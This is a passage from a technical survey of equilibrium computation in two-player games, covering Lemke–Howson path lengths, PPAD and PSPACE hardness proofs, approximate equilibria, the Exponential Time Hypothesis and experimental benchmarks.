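*Unit Vector Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2016) combines the two ideas, so that one dual cyclic polytope is enough and the support is hard to guess. In a unit vector game, every column of A contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each column has exactly one best row, which several columns may share. Q then has such a simple shape that we can work with P alone, replacing the label of each column with the label of the row that is best against it. Any vertex of P other than the origin that has all the labels 1 to m corresponds to an equilibrium, and the Lemke–Howson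 path, projected onto P, is the path that Morris studied.

Their hard examples have m rows and 3m columns, with m even. The facets of P that correspond to columns have row labels, arranged in three blocks. For m = 6 the blocks are 645231, 132546 and 645231, and the first and third are Morris's. Each equilibrium uses all the rows, and each of m/2 pairs of columns can come from any of the three blocks, so there are 3^(m/2) equilibria. Even with the extra blocks, the Lemke–Howson paths are as long as Morris's.

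The table below compares the four families, where d is the number of rows in the game and constant factors are left out. The fourth column assumes that the algorithm tests only supports in which both players use d strategies.

| Games | Size | Equilibria | Supports tested in random order | Shortest Lemke–Howson path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cyclic polytopes, square | d × d | 1 | 1 | 1.43ᵈ |
| Two cyclic polytopes, nonsquare | d × 2d | 2.41ᵈ/√d | 1.66ᵈ | 1.43ᵈ |
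| Morris's polytopes as imitation games | d × d | 1 | 1 | 1.25ᵈ |
| Unit vector games with three blocks | d × 3d | 1.73ᵈ | 3.90ᵈ/√d | 1.25ᵈ |

The 3.90ᵈ in the last row overstates the difficulty. Each unit vector appears three times among the columns of A, and an algorithm that uses this repetition can test only those supports that contain one copy of each. It then needs about 1.73ᵈ attempts, which is still exponential.

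Unit vector games can also favor Lemke–Howson. Suppose the row player wants to match the column player, while the column player's best responses to rows 1 to n form a single cycle through all n columns. The only equilibrium uses every strategy. An enumeration that starts with small supports must first check exponentially many of them, but Lemke–Howson adds one strategy at a time around the cycle and finishes in 2n steps.

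Long paths do not necessarily make the problem itself hard. László Végh and von Stengel later gave an algorithm that finds a second completely labeled vertex of any labeled dual cyclic polytope of even dimension in nearly linear time. It uses a graph with one node per label and an edge between any two labels that are neighbors on the ring of facets. Because the ones in a Gale string come in adjacent pairs, each completely labeled vertex corresponds to a perfect matching, a set of edges that touches every node exactly once. In Morris's polytope with d = 4, the labels around the ring are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 2, 3, 1. The starting vertex corresponds to the matching {1–2, 3–4} and the equilibrium to {2–4, 1–3}. The path with label 1 missing takes six steps between them. The number of steps grows exponentially with the dimension, but the matching algorithm remains fast.

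### What carries over to Govindan–Wilson

With a bonus on a single strategy, the Govindan–Wilson path turns at the same corners as the Lemke–Howson path, so the paths for the 2d single-strategy bonuses are also exponentially long. In the 6 × 6 game above, the path for a bonus on row 1 has 87 straight segments before λ first reaches 0.

The paths also stay exponentially long when the bonus vector g changes slightly. At each corner of a Lemke–Howson path in a nondegenerate game, exactly one probability or shortfall reaches zero, so a small enough change in g moves the corners slightly but the supports still change in the same order. Small bonuses for the other player's strategies can add a few segments at the start, where λ is very large. A randomly drawn g therefore has a positive probability of giving an exponentially long path. The construction does not show whether this probability is close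 to one or vanishingly small, so it leaves open how the global Newton method performs on these games with a typical g.

The van den Elzen–Talman algorithm can follow an exponentially long path even when it starts arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. Let (x̂, ŷ) be the equilibrium of one of the square games, and let the algorithm start from p = x̂ and q = ŷ + εδ, where the entries of δ sum to zero. All rows have the same payoff against ŷ, so the row player's bonuses Aq equal a constant plus εAδ. Because both players use all their strategies in this equilibrium and the game is nondegenerate, one can choose δ so that Aδ is, up to a constant, a bonus on any single row. A small ε keeps all the probabilities in q positive, and its size only rescales λ. The algorithm can therefore follow the exponentially long Lemke–Howson path. The number of segments depends on the direction in which the starting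 pair deviates from the equilibrium, not on its distance.

In 2006 Savani and von Stengel asked whether a randomized start would solve their games quickly on average, and left the question open. They considered starting from a random pair of mixed strategies or, more generally, using a random covering vector in Lemke's algorithm. Their hope came from Nimrod Megiddo's 1986 analysis of random linear complementarity problems that do not come from games. On those problems, Lemke's algorithm takes exponential expected time if the covering vector consists of ones, but only quadratic expected time if its entries are ε, ε², ε³ and so on. In his thesis, Savani describes first experiments with a related start as encouraging, but does not report how that start performs on the hard games.

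## Complexity proofs: how hard it is to find an equilibrium, or the end of a given path

A long path shows that one algorithm is slow, but another may still find an equilibrium quickly. On Morris's polytopes, the Lemke–Howson path is exponentially long, yet a matching algorithm finds an equilibrium in nearly linear time. Ruling out every fast algorithm requires an argument about the problem itself. The difficulty varies greatly depending on whether the task is to find any equilibrium, the equilibrium at the end of a particular path, or strategies from which neither player can gain much by deviating.

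### Equilibria as ends of lines

Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes", and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. NP-completeness does not suit the problem of finding an equilibrium, because every finite game has one. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined classes of search problems according to the argument that guarantees they have a solution. In the class PPAD, the guarantee comes from following a directed path.

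The problem that defines PPAD is End of the Line. Its graph has 2ᵇ points, one for each string of b bits. A successor circuit and a predecessor circuit each map every b-bit string to a b-bit string. An arrow leads from v to w if the successor circuit maps v to w and the predecessor circuit maps w to v. Every point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of lines, loops and isolated points. The string of b zeros has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find another point with exactly one arrow.

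Such a point exists because the line that starts at the zeros must have another end, and checking a proposed point takes only a few runs of the circuits. Finding one seems harder, since the line can pass through exponentially many points and the circuits give only one arrow at a time. A search problem belongs to PPAD if a polynomial-time program can turn each instance into an instance of End of the Line, and turn any solution of that instance back into a solution of the original.

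Lemke–Howson provides this translation for bimatrix games. For a fixed missing label k, a string of 2(m + n) bits describes a pair of vertices of P and Q. Each bit corresponds to one inequality and is 1 if that inequality holds with equality. A string is an isolated point unless it describes a pair that has every label except possibly k. For the other strings, the circuits find the neighbors by pivoting. The sign of the determinant that defines the index determines which neighbor comes next, so the circuits can direct a line without tracing it back to its start. The artificial equilibrium takes the place of the string of zeros, and every other end of a line is an equilibrium of the game. The lexicographic rule handles degenerate games.

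In the 3 × 2 example with label 2 missing, only eight of the 1,024 strings have arrows, and they form the two paths found earlier. All three equilibria are valid answers to End of the Line, although the path from the artificial equilibrium reaches only one of them.

### Building a game around a circuit

This translation shows that finding an equilibrium is no harder than End of the Line. In 2005 Constantinos Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved a converse for games with four players: every problem in PPAD translates into the problem of finding an equilibrium up to a tiny error. A problem in PPAD with this property is called PPAD-complete. Within months, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two-player games, which had seemed easier because their equilibria are rational and Lemke–Howson computes them exactly.

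The proof turns the two circuits of End of the Line into a game in four stages, which Goldberg and colleagues recall in detail.

1. **Lines become tubes.** Cut the unit cube into 2³ᵇ small cubes and give each one of four colors. Three faces of the unit cube have colors 1, 2 and 3, and the rest of its surface has color 0. Inside, each line of the graph becomes a thin tube in which colors 1, 2 and 3 run side by side, surrounded by color 0. All four colors meet only where a line ends.
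2. **Colors become movements.** Colors 1, 2 and 3 move a point slightly forward in the first, second and third coordinate, and color 0 moves it back in all three. Between the centers of the small cubes the movements blend. They cancel only where all four colors have equal weight, so a point that stays in place marks the end of a line.
3. **Arithmetic becomes players.** A circuit computes these movements with simple operations on numbers between 0 and 1, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger one. A small group of players with two strategies each, 0 and 1, imitates each operation. The probability that a player chooses strategy 1 represents a number.
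4. **Many players become two.** The players form two groups, and each player's payoff depends only on players in the other group. The row player takes over one group and the column player takes over the other, with two pure strategies for each player represented. Additional payoffs, by which one player gains from matching the other and the other from avoiding a match, force both to spread their probability over everyone they represent.

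Players can do arithmetic, such as addition. Suppose that two players choose strategy 1 with probabilities p and q. Add a player w, who chooses strategy 1 with probability r, and a player u, who gets on average p + q for strategy 0 and r for strategy 1. Player w gets 1 for choosing differently from u and 0 otherwise. If r were greater than p + q, u would choose 1, so w would choose 0 and r would be 0, a contradiction. If r is less than p + q, u chooses 0, so w chooses 1 and r is 1. In equilibrium, r therefore equals p + q, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1.

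The resulting bimatrix game is only polynomially larger than the two circuits, and each of its equilibria gives the end of a line. A polynomial-time algorithm for bimatrix games would therefore solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, but the evidence is weaker than for NP-complete problems, because P = NP would imply polynomial-time algorithms for all of PPAD and nobody has proved the converse.

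Later work has shown that finding an equilibrium stays hard under many restrictions on the games. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, cite a 2021 proof by Bilò and Mavronicolas that the problem remains PPAD-complete for symmetric bimatrix games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that it is PPAD-complete for zero-sum games between two teams whose members share a goal but cannot fully coordinate, although zero-sum games between two individuals are easy to solve. Kontogiannis and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium with index +1 is complete for PPADS, a related class in which only path ends with an incoming arrow count as solutions.

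With three or more players, equilibria can be irrational, and PPAD-completeness concerns approximate equilibria. Finding exact ones is complete for FIXP, a class that Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined through fixed points of algebraic circuits. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, extended FIXP-completeness to games in which every player has three strategies and cares only about how many others choose each one.

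### The end of one particular line

End of the Line becomes much harder if the solution must be the other end of the line that starts at the zeros. Papadimitriou also showed in 1994 that this version is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE, which contains NP, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time.

The line can represent a computation. Each point is a possible state of a machine's memory, and each arrow is a step of the machine. One can design the machine so that every state determines the previous state as well as the next, so each point has at most one arrow in and one out. The line from the initial state then ends at the final state, which contains the answer. A machine with b bits of memory can run for up to 2ᵇ steps, so the line can be exponentially long. It is easy to check that a given point is the end of some line, but there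 is no known quick way to check that it is the end of the line from the initial state.

The same gap exists for Lemke–Howson. It is easy to check that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but no efficient way is known to check that it is the one a given missing label leads to. The index rules out some candidates but seldom leaves only one. If a game has a single equilibrium, the path must end there, so checking that a pair is an equilibrium is enough. Savani and von Stengel's square games have a single equilibrium, so they cannot show that finding the end of a path is harder than finding an equilibrium.

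Goldberg and colleagues proved that, for several path-following methods, finding the equilibrium the method would return is PSPACE-complete. Membership in PSPACE is easy to show, since a program that follows a path needs to store only its current position. The proof of PSPACE-hardness reuses the colored cube, with two changes.

First, the construction has to preserve which ends are connected as well as where the ends are, so it uses three dimensions. Lines drawn in a plane may have to cross, and the standard way of removing a crossing reconnects the four pieces differently. The ends remain the same, so finding any end is still PPAD-complete, but each end may now be connected to a different one. Goldberg and colleagues left open whether finding the end connected to a given one is PSPACE-complete in two dimensions.

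Second, a homotopy needs a continuous map, but the original construction allowed jumps. Goldberg and colleagues therefore cut each small cube into twelve tetrahedra and interpolate the movements linearly within each tetrahedron.

### How the path follows the circuit

The homotopy starts from the map of a basic coloring, in which everything inside the cube has color 0. This map has only one fixed point, close to the corner of the cube where the line from the zeros begins. As a parameter t rises from 0 to 1, the map deforms into the map of the full coloring with all its tubes.

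Outside the tubes both colorings have color 0, so both maps move every point back in all three coordinates. Every intermediate map lies between the two in each coordinate, so it does the same. No map in the homotopy therefore has a fixed point outside the tubes. The tubes of different lines lie at least three small cubes apart, so a continuous path of fixed points cannot cross from one to another. The path starts in the tube of the line from the zeros and stays there. At t = 1, the only fixed point in that tube is at its far end, so the homotopy finds the other end of this line.

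The game's equilibrium probabilities represent a point in the cube and every intermediate result the circuits need to determine the movement at that point. As the path advances through the tube, these probabilities change, and the payoffs make the players recompute the circuits at the new point. Each arrow of the graph corresponds to a stretch of tube, so following the path takes the equilibrium through the machine's computation in order.

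The parameter t can fall as well as rise along the path. Goldberg and colleagues multiply the full coloring's movements by 10 in one thin layer and by 1/10 in another, and every stretch of tube crosses both layers. A fixed point on the path can lie in the first layer only if t is at most 1/4, and in the second only if t is at least 3/4. The path crosses the layers alternately, so t reverses direction exponentially many times.

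The construction represents t within a game by adding a "switch" player, whose probability of choosing strategy 1 determines how far the deformation has gone. Before the conversion to two players, the switch player receives a small payoff for strategy 1, which selects the full coloring. The two-player game then gives both players an extra strategy. In the starting game of the linear tracing procedure, this strategy has payoff 1 and every other strategy has payoff 0. As t rises, the players stop using it. Until then, the probability they still place on it creates a bonus for the switch to stay with the basic coloring. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the switch moves to the full coloring, possibly with reversals. The equilibrium the procedure selects therefore gives the end of the line.

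Harsanyi and Selten's procedure derives its starting game from a prior instead of choosing it freely. To cover this case, Goldberg and colleagues give each player an extra strategy that loses its owner 10. Neither player uses theirs in equilibrium, but it affects the opponent's payoffs against the uniform prior. They set these payoffs so that the first strategy earns 1 against the prior and the others earn 0, which restores the starting game above. The van den Elzen–Talman algorithm with a uniform starting point is therefore PSPACE-complete to implement. So are the algorithms of Herings and van den Elzen and of Herings and Peeters, which follow the same homotopy with different numerical techniques.

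### Every missing label leads to a hard answer

A user of Lemke–Howson can choose any of the m + n labels, so a hardness proof for one label would leave open whether another leads to an easy answer. Goldberg and colleagues rule this out by placing two copies of the circuit game inside a larger game. If the players choose strategies from different copies, the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 0. If they choose from the same copy, both get between 0.4 and 0.6. The row player does better when the copies differ and the column player does better when they match, so both keep using both copies.

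The bonus for the missing label can apply to a strategy in at most one copy. In the other copy, two additional strategies for each player supply the bonus that controls the switch. Let X be the total probability of these four strategies, so X can range from 0 to 2. When one player uses their additional strategies, the other gets a bonus for keeping a switch at the basic coloring. Because either player might receive this bonus, the circuit game has two switches, one for each player, and simulates the full coloring only if both are on.

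X is at least 1 at the start of every Lemke–Howson path and at most 1/25 at the end. Since X changes continuously, it must equal 1/4 for a last time somewhere on the path. At that point, the bonus is still large enough to hold at least one switch at the basic coloring. By the end of the path, the bonus is too small to do this, and both switches are on. In between, the copy goes through the same deformation as under the tracing procedure, so its strategies at the end of the path give the other end of the line.

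Finding any of the equilibria that Lemke–Howson can return from the artificial equilibrium is therefore PSPACE-complete. If PSPACE contains problems without polynomial-time algorithms, as nearly everyone believes, no algorithm, pivoting or not, can compute even one of these equilibria in polynomial time on every game. Savani and von Stengel's lower bound applies only to pivoting but doesn't depend on this assumption. Both results concern the worst case, and the games in the PSPACE proof encode whole circuits, so the proof doesn't show how common hard games are.

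### Consequences for the global Newton method

Goldberg and colleagues do not discuss Govindan and Wilson's method, but the hardness result for Lemke–Howson extends to it. The problem is to find the first equilibrium on the global Newton path, given a bimatrix game and a bonus vector g. If g has a single positive entry, this is the equilibrium that Lemke–Howson finds. The problem therefore includes the Lemke–Howson problem as a special case and is PSPACE-hard.

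Finding the end of a given path is also in PSPACE. In a bimatrix game the path consists of straight segments, and a program can follow it by storing only the strategies currently in use, the direction of travel and the position. The stored numbers are ratios of determinants, so their length is polynomial in the input size however many segments the path has. A lexicographic rule can break any ties that g causes.

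The problem is already PSPACE-complete for one simple bonus vector g, which has an entry of 1 for each player's first strategy and 0 elsewhere, so that each player's first strategy is dominant when λ is large. This follows from the result for the tracing procedure. As before, dividing the payoffs at stage t by t turns the procedure into a homotopy with a bonus, here λ = (1 − t)/t on both players' first strategies. Goldberg and colleagues extend the tracing result to approximate equilibria of games with more than two players, and the inclusion in PSPACE also holds for the global Newton method.

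The hardness applies when g is part of the problem. A program that chooses g itself only has to find some equilibrium, which is a PPAD-complete problem. Each segment of a path takes polynomial time to follow, so if some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm, then under any polynomial-time rule for choosing g, some games have paths with more than polynomially many segments. If some problem in PPAD also has no fast randomized algorithm, the same holds for the expected number of segments when g is drawn at random. These results don't show whether a random g solves Savani and von Stengel's games quickly.

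Replacing the path with a process in which players adjust their strategies over time may not make an equilibrium easier to find. In *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) proved that every nondegenerate game has dynamics that always converge to an equilibrium, but they conjecture that no rule with easily computed steps can do this for all such games unless P = PPAD.

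### Approximate equilibria

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. An ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. It need not be close to an exact equilibrium. Path-following algorithms produce approximate equilibria along the way. On a Lemke–Howson path with a bonus λ on row k, the column player plays a best response and the row player could gain exactly xₖλ by deviating. In the example with label 2 missing, x₂ is 3/5 and λ is 1 after the third step, so the row player could gain 3/5. The row player's payoffs range from 0 to 6, so after rescaling this is a 0.1-approximate equilibrium.

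An error of 1/2 is easy to achieve. The construction starts with any row, finds the best column against it, and then finds the best row against that column. The row player mixes the two rows equally and the column player plays the column. The second row is a best response to the column, and the column is a best response to the first row, so each player loses at most 1/2. Deng and colleagues list polynomial-time algorithms with smaller errors of about 0.3393 from 2008, 1/3 from 2023 and 0.30954 from 2026, each plus an arbitrarily small constant.

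For any fixed ε, a 2003 algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an ε-approximate equilibrium of an n × n game in quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n). If one draws a number of pure strategies proportional to (log n)/ε² from each player's equilibrium strategy and has each player mix equally over the draws, the result is an ε-approximate equilibrium with positive probability. Some ε-approximate equilibrium must therefore have this form, and the algorithm finds one by trying all collections of that many pure strategies for each player.

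Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng showed that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-complete if ε shrinks like a power of 1/n. If the problem were also PPAD-complete for constant ε, the sampling algorithm would give a quasi-polynomial algorithm for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers consider this implausible, so a lower bound for constant ε needs a more precise assumption about the time needed to solve End of the Line.

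The Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD states that every deterministic algorithm for End of the Line needs time 2^(Ω̃(M)), where M is the length of the description of the two circuits. Here Ω̃(M) means at least proportional to M, up to factors that are powers of log M. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that under this hypothesis there is a constant ε > 0 for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of an n × n game takes time n^(log^(1−o(1)) n), where o(1) is a quantity that goes to zero as n grows. The exponent matches that of the sampling algorithm except for the o(1) term.

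The logarithm of this running time is log² n, and the square comes from the size of the game. A reduction of this kind turns circuits of length M into a game with about 2^(√M) pure strategies. Then log n is about √M, so a running time of 2^M is about 2^(log² n), or n^(log n). The proof also has to keep small payoff errors from hiding mistakes in the simulated computation, so Rubinstein adapted techniques from probabilistically checkable proofs, which encode a proof so that any error shows up in many places.

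The theorem gives no useful value for the constant, so a polynomial-time algorithm might still exist for a wide range of values below 0.30954. It also applies to a program that follows a Lemke–Howson path and stops as soon as the possible gain xₖλ is at most ε. Under the hypothesis, for Rubinstein's ε, there are games in which this program needs more than polynomially many pivots whichever label is missing.

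Deng and colleagues proved that for every ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which the quasi-polynomial lower bound holds. In their construction, each player chooses a sequence of strategy combinations from a smaller game, and a filter repeatedly discards combinations that do badly against the others' choices. Few choices survive, so the average payoff is near zero. Unless the players' choices reveal an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game, each player could switch to a sequence that almost always survives and earn nearly 1. Under the hypothesis, therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve even a nearly useless guarantee, such as ε = 0.99, if the number of players is large enough.

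Liu found a sharp threshold for games with n players and three strategies in which only the number of players choosing each strategy matters. An equilibrium with error 1/nᵃ can be found in polynomial time if a is less than 1, but under the hypothesis, finding one takes about n^(log n) time if a is 1 or more.

### The PCP theorem for PPAD

Two results from October 2026 concern the assumptions behind these lower bounds. Lance Fortnow's catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the first, *A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD*, as a manuscript by an internal OpenAI model.

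The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem for NP implies that it is NP-hard even to tell whether all of a set of simple constraints can be satisfied, or at most a certain fraction of them. In 2016, Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured a counterpart for PPAD, namely that in a game with many players it is PPAD-hard even to find strategies with which all but a small constant fraction of the players are close to a best response. The earlier reductions do not show this, because a few players who fail to compute their gates correctly can spoil the whole simulation.

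OpenAI's model proved the conjecture with a reduction that, as Deng and colleagues note, is quasilinear, meaning that it turns an instance of length M into one of length M times a power of log M. The length matters because a quadratic increase would weaken a lower bound of 2^M to 2^(√M) in terms of the new length.

The theorem removes one assumption from results that relied on the conjecture. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* that, if the conjecture holds, it is PPAD-hard to compute certain market equilibria in which every buyer's purchases are only approximately optimal. That result now holds without the conjecture. Golowich's lower bound for bimatrix games whose ε shrinks with n had assumed both the conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, and now needs only the hypothesis. Hardness for constant ε in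 bimatrix games still depends on the hypothesis, because the sampling algorithm is still an obstacle to PPAD-hardness.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The other result concerns the original Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is about 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether one can set n true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause has at most three variables or negated variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(εn).

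Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe the results, the algorithms count the satisfying settings of a formula whose clauses have any fixed maximum length, in time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The factor log log n / √(log n) goes to zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2^(εn) for every ε > 0. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has a formal proof in the Lean proof checker. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof does too, for a bound with (log log n)² in place of log log n. A simpler refutation followed in November, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

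The refutation affects the PPAD version only slightly. A solution to End of the Line is a string that passes a simple test with the two circuits. One can write this test as a 3SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to the number s of gates in the circuits. The new algorithms therefore solve End of the Line in time 2^(O(s log log s / √(log s))), which disproves a strict version of the hypothesis with an exponent proportional to s. But the version that Rubinstein and later authors use already allows the exponent to be smaller by a factor of any fixed power of log s, and the new algorithms save less than a factor of √(log s). Deng and colleagues conclude that the refutations "do not directly contradict" this version.

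Rubinstein's lower bound doesn't change, because a power of log M is a power of log log n in terms of the game's size, and the o(1) in the exponent absorbs it.

No published result settles whether the hypothesis for PPAD is true. Because End of the Line translates into 3SAT, an algorithm for 3SAT with a much larger saving, such as time 2^(s^0.99) for a formula of size s, would refute the hypothesis. Lower bounds for 3SAT would not prove it, since End of the Line could have a fast algorithm even if 3SAT is hard. The October results make such hypotheses less safe to assume, but they fall far short of a saving of this size.

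Brunner and colleagues propose basing lower bounds on an older conjecture by Stearns and Hunt (1990). It states that, for every constant δ > 0, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−δ)). The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture. An analogous assumption for PPAD would preserve nearly all of Rubinstein's bound. If End of the Line took longer than 2^(M^(1−δ)) for every δ > 0, then, with log n about √M, finding an approximate equilibrium would take longer than n^(log^(1−2δ) n) for every δ > 0.

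The new 3SAT algorithms have no practical use for computing equilibria either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

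## Random games, benchmarks and software

The hardness proofs concern worst-case games. Games with random payoffs are usually much easier to solve, because most of them have an equilibrium in which each player uses very few strategies.

### Equilibria of random games

If every payoff of an n × n game is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each column has one best row and each row has one best column, and all 2n of these are independent and uniformly random. A cell is a pure equilibrium if its row is best against its column and its column is best against its row. This happens with probability 1/n², and there are n² cells, so a random game of any size has one pure equilibrium on average. The probability of at least one is 7/8 for a 2 × 2 game and about 65% for a 20 × 20 game, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as n grows.

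In 2005 Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved that a large random game very probably has an equilibrium in which neither player uses more than two strategies. An algorithm that tries small supports first therefore finds an equilibrium in polynomial time with high probability. Approximate equilibria are even easier to find. Li and colleagues cite a result that if both players of a large random game play all their strategies equally often, then with high probability neither can gain more than about √((log n)/n) by deviating. This bound is 0.083 for n = 1,000 strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1.

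These proofs do not cover Lemke–Howson, because its path can end at a different equilibrium even when one with small supports exists. If the label of row i is missing, the row player starts with row i and the column player responds with the best column j. The algorithm stops after these two steps if row i is also the best row against column j. This happens with probability 1/n. Longer paths are harder to analyze, so the evidence on whether the average number of pivots grows polynomially comes from experiments.

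### Noise does not remove the hardness

Few games that people want to solve are completely random. Smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced, deals with inputs between the worst case and the completely random. It adds small random noise to every number in an arbitrary input and measures an algorithm's average running time over that noise. In 2004 Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex algorithm's smoothed running time is polynomial, although without the noise it takes exponential time on Klee and Minty's linear programs.

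Lemke–Howson uses the same pivots, so many researchers expected the same result for it. Chen, Deng and Teng discuss two such conjectures in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). The Smoothed Lemke–Howson Conjecture was that Lemke–Howson takes polynomial time on noisy games, and the weaker Smoothed 2-Nash Conjecture was that at least one algorithm does.

Both are false unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomized algorithm. If the noise changes each payoff by at most σ, a player who deviates from an equilibrium of the noisy game gains at most 2σ in the original game. An algorithm that quickly solves noisy games therefore quickly finds 2σ-approximate equilibria of the original games. Chen, Deng and Teng had proved that finding such approximate equilibria is PPAD-complete if σ shrinks like a power of 1/n.

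The argument does not work for noise of constant size, because finding an approximate equilibrium with constant error takes only quasi-polynomial time. Chen, Deng and Teng conjectured that such noise makes the problem easy. Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020) refuted this as well in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, proving that, for some constant ε > 0, finding an equilibrium stays PPAD-hard under a randomized reduction for every noise distribution on [−ε, ε].

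Their proof starts with a hard b × b game with payoff matrices P and Q, and replaces every strategy with many identical copies. If the players spread their probability over many copies, the noise in the payoffs averages out, and adding up the probabilities of the copies gives an approximate equilibrium of the hard game. This argument can fail if an equilibrium uses only a few copies, where the noise happens to be favorable. Random games often have such equilibria, as the 63% shows.

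To prevent them, Boodaghians and colleagues add a large random matrix Z to the row player's payoffs and subtract it from the column player's. A cell where Z is very good for one player is very bad for the other, so all equilibria of a random zero-sum game are spread over many strategies. Most of the proof shows that they remain spread out after the noise is added. The resulting payoffs are

A = P′ + Z + noise and B = Q′ − Z + noise,

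where P′ and Q′ are the enlarged matrices.

Each pivot takes polynomial time, so unless PPAD is easy for randomized algorithms, Lemke–Howson needs more than polynomially many pivots on some games even after the noise is added, whichever label is missing. The same applies to the global Newton method with a random bonus vector. But the theorem concerns very large games, because the proof uses a hard game of size b = n^0.01, and even b = 2 requires n = 2¹⁰⁰ strategies per player.

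### Path lengths in experiments

Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan (2008), in *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm*, measured path lengths on uniformly random games, in which every payoff comes from the same uniform distribution. They wrote their own implementation because Gambit's was slow and did not record the number of pivots. On games larger than 100 × 100, Gambit often failed to finish within 120 seconds.

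Across 100,000 games of various sizes, the average number of pivots grew roughly like a polynomial of degree seven. The curve was fitted to games with at most a few hundred strategies per player, a range over which a high-degree polynomial is hard to distinguish from slow exponential growth.

Path lengths were also very unevenly distributed. In about 7.5 million runs on 20 × 20 games, the most common path length was two steps, the minimum, and three quarters of the runs took at most 34 steps. Covering 99.5% of the runs requires a limit of more than 200 steps. The distributions for 40 and 100 strategies had the same shape but were more spread out.

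### Choosing the missing label

A few long paths raise the average, so it helps to abandon them early. Codenotti and colleagues first measured how much an ideal choice of label would save. They followed the paths for all labels in 100,000 random 40 × 40 games and kept the shortest in each. These shortest paths never took more than 12 steps. Their average length was about 2.8 steps and fell slightly as the games grew.

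Pure equilibria explain much of this. If row i and column j form a pure equilibrium, dropping either of their labels leads to it in two steps. At least 63% of large random games therefore have a two-step path. Since the average is 2.8, the other games need only about four steps with the best label.

*Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) describes a version of Lemke–Howson that searches for the best label by following the paths for all labels in parallel, one pivot at a time, until one of them ends. This requires a separate table of equations for every label. In the format that Codenotti and colleagues use, the 2,000 tables for a 1000 × 1000 game would take about 64 gigabytes of memory, and their computer had four.

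Codenotti and colleagues instead try the labels one after another with a cap on the number of pivots:

1. Start at the artificial equilibrium with the first label missing and follow the path for at most 10 pivots.
2. If the path has not ended, discard it and start again with the next label.
3. If all the other labels have failed, follow the path for the last label to its end, however long it is.

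The first two steps need at most 10(2n − 1) pivots, so the total grows linearly with n as long as the third step is rarely necessary. On random 100 × 100 games, the program almost never reached the last label when the cap was above 20. A cap of about 10 gave the lowest average number of pivots, and the best cap hardly changed with the size of the game.

Each pivot updates a table whose size is proportional to n², so one would expect the running time to grow like n³. The times that Codenotti and colleagues report grow slightly faster than this:

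| Strategies per player | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 1.6 |
| 600 | 5.1 |
| 800 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 27.7 |
| 1,200 | 57.7 |

The experiments used a Sun workstation with two dual-core 2.6 GHz AMD Opteron processors. A modern computer would be faster, but running time should grow similarly with n.

### Games with opposed interests

The heuristic depends on the game having short paths. Codenotti and colleagues also tested covariance games, in which the two payoffs in each cell come from a normal distribution with correlation ρ. At ρ = 1 the players have identical payoffs, and at ρ = −1 the game is zero-sum. A negative ρ makes pure equilibria less likely, since a cell that is good for one player tends to be bad for the other.

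On 20 × 20 covariance games, the average path length rose steeply as ρ fell below zero and peaked at about ρ = −0.7. The equilibria the algorithm found there used slightly less than half of the strategies, and short paths were much rarer than in uniformly random games. Codenotti and colleagues therefore doubted that any heuristic of this kind would help.

Porter and colleagues found the same difficulty with a different algorithm. Their method enumerates pairs of supports, trying those of equal size first, from small to large. After choosing the row player's support, it discards every column that another column beats against all the chosen rows. It then solves a linear program for each remaining pair of supports. They compared it with Gambit's Lemke–Howson program on a cluster of 2.4 GHz Pentium computers, with a limit of 30 minutes per game.

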